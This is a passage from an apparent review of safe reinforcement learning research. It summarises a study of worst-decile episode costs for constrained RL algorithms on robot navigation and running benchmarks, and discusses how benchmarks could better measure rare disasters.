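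Tetteh and Fleming measured cost tails, which benchmark reports usually leave out. They trained policies with five standard algorithms that limit expected cost, then ran each policy for 100 episodes on navigation tasks in which a small robot moves among hazards. SAC-, TRPO- and PPO-Lagrangian add a multiplier to SAC, TRPO and PPO, while CPO and FOCOPS build the constraint into the policy update. The cost budget was 25, and each row of results averages one to four training runs.

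| Algorithm | Task | Return | Mean cost | Worst-decile cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
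| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine rows the mean cost was also well over budget, so the mean alone would have been enough to identify those policies as unsafe. Only CPO on PointGoal1 kept its mean cost within budget while exceeding the budget in the tail, and it hardly performed the task.

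Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger constraints from four families, in 38 training runs with one seed each:

- **Feasibility gating** pursues reward only in states from which a learned model predicts that the agent can stay safe.
- **Budget as state** adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes and penalises it for overspending.
- **Tail-driven multipliers** raise the price of cost according to the ten most recent training episodes.
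- **Quantile critics** predict the whole distribution of future cost for each action and penalise its upper end.

All four families failed in the same way. As the constraint tightened, return fell towards zero, but the worst-decile cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, where the paper tested the last two families, it stayed between 200 and 420. Some of these runs drew a quarter of each training batch from the costliest 10 per cent of stored steps, but that wasn't enough either. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, so any penalty on danger also penalises the task.

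Results were much better on running tasks with a speed limit. The paper's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with a multiplier fixed by hand for each task. It kept the worst-decile cost within the budget of 25 on every seed for three of four running tasks, and on four of five seeds for the fourth. On HalfCheetah, its return was 2,868 with a worst-decile cost of 0, while SAC-Lagrangian's was 3,255 with a worst-decile cost of 597. The tail-specific parts weren't essential, since a version that penalised only the mean predicted cost was also safe on both tasks where it was tested. So was SAC-Lagrangian when trained with a budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25, though with a single seed.

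They explain the difference by how often a policy can be safe and successful in the same episode. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's 200 test episodes were within budget and most had high returns. On PointButton1, only 7 per cent were within budget. The explanation fits all eight tasks, but the successes were all on running tasks and the failures all on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. In a one-seed experiment on PointGoal1, the worst-decile cost was 41 with one hazard, 82 with four, 177 with eight and 397 with 16. With two hazards, the robot earned no reward and its worst-decile cost was still 116, although 94 per cent of its episodes were within budget.

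These findings need not contradict the near-perfect record of EVO and SteinGate on PointGoal1. Chemingui and colleagues trained for ten times as many steps, and both algorithms' returns were much lower than the 25 that Tetteh and Fleming's best policies earned. The two studies also measured different things. Suppose 1.3 per cent of SteinGate's episodes are over budget and the rest of its worst tenth cost 10 on average. Its tail would then be safe only if the episodes over budget cost less than about 125 on average, which can't be determined from the share of episodes within budget.

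### Limits of the benchmarks

A worst decile calculated from 100 episodes is an average of ten numbers, as Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge. If a policy has a failure that costs 1,000 in 1 per cent of episodes, the failure raises the true worst-decile cost by about 100, four times the budget, but 37 per cent of 100-episode tests would contain no failure. The measure is reliable only for failures that happen in several episodes out of a hundred.

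The failures in these benchmarks are at least that common. For one SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah, 85 of 200 episodes cost more than ten times the budget. The nine rows in the table cover 25 trained policies and 2,500 test episodes. If every policy had also carried the same risk of disaster as the robot, the chance of seeing at least one disaster in those episodes would have been about 2.5 per cent. A full training run of 10 million steps, or about 10,000 episodes, would usually miss it too.

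Longer tests alone wouldn't solve the problem. With episode costs capped at 1,000, as in the speed-limit tasks, a disaster that happens once in 100,000 episodes hardly changes the expected cost or the worst-decile cost. An algorithm that prevented it would score the same, within any realistic margin of error, as one that didn't.

The high costs also build up gradually. Tetteh and Fleming plotted cost over time and found that the worst navigation episodes accumulated violations over much of the run. Because these episodes are longer or more frequent versions of ordinary mistakes, extrapolating from moderately high costs has the best chance of working on them. Success there is little evidence that it would work for a disaster with a separate cause, such as the gust in the robot example.

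A benchmark designer could add such a disaster with a known small probability and a cost far above the budget. To score a policy, the designer would force the event in a few hundred episodes, measure how often the policy fails and multiply by the known probability. Ciosek and Whiteson's mountain car, with its thousandfold penalties in one episode out of 100, already has this structure, though its event is much less rare.
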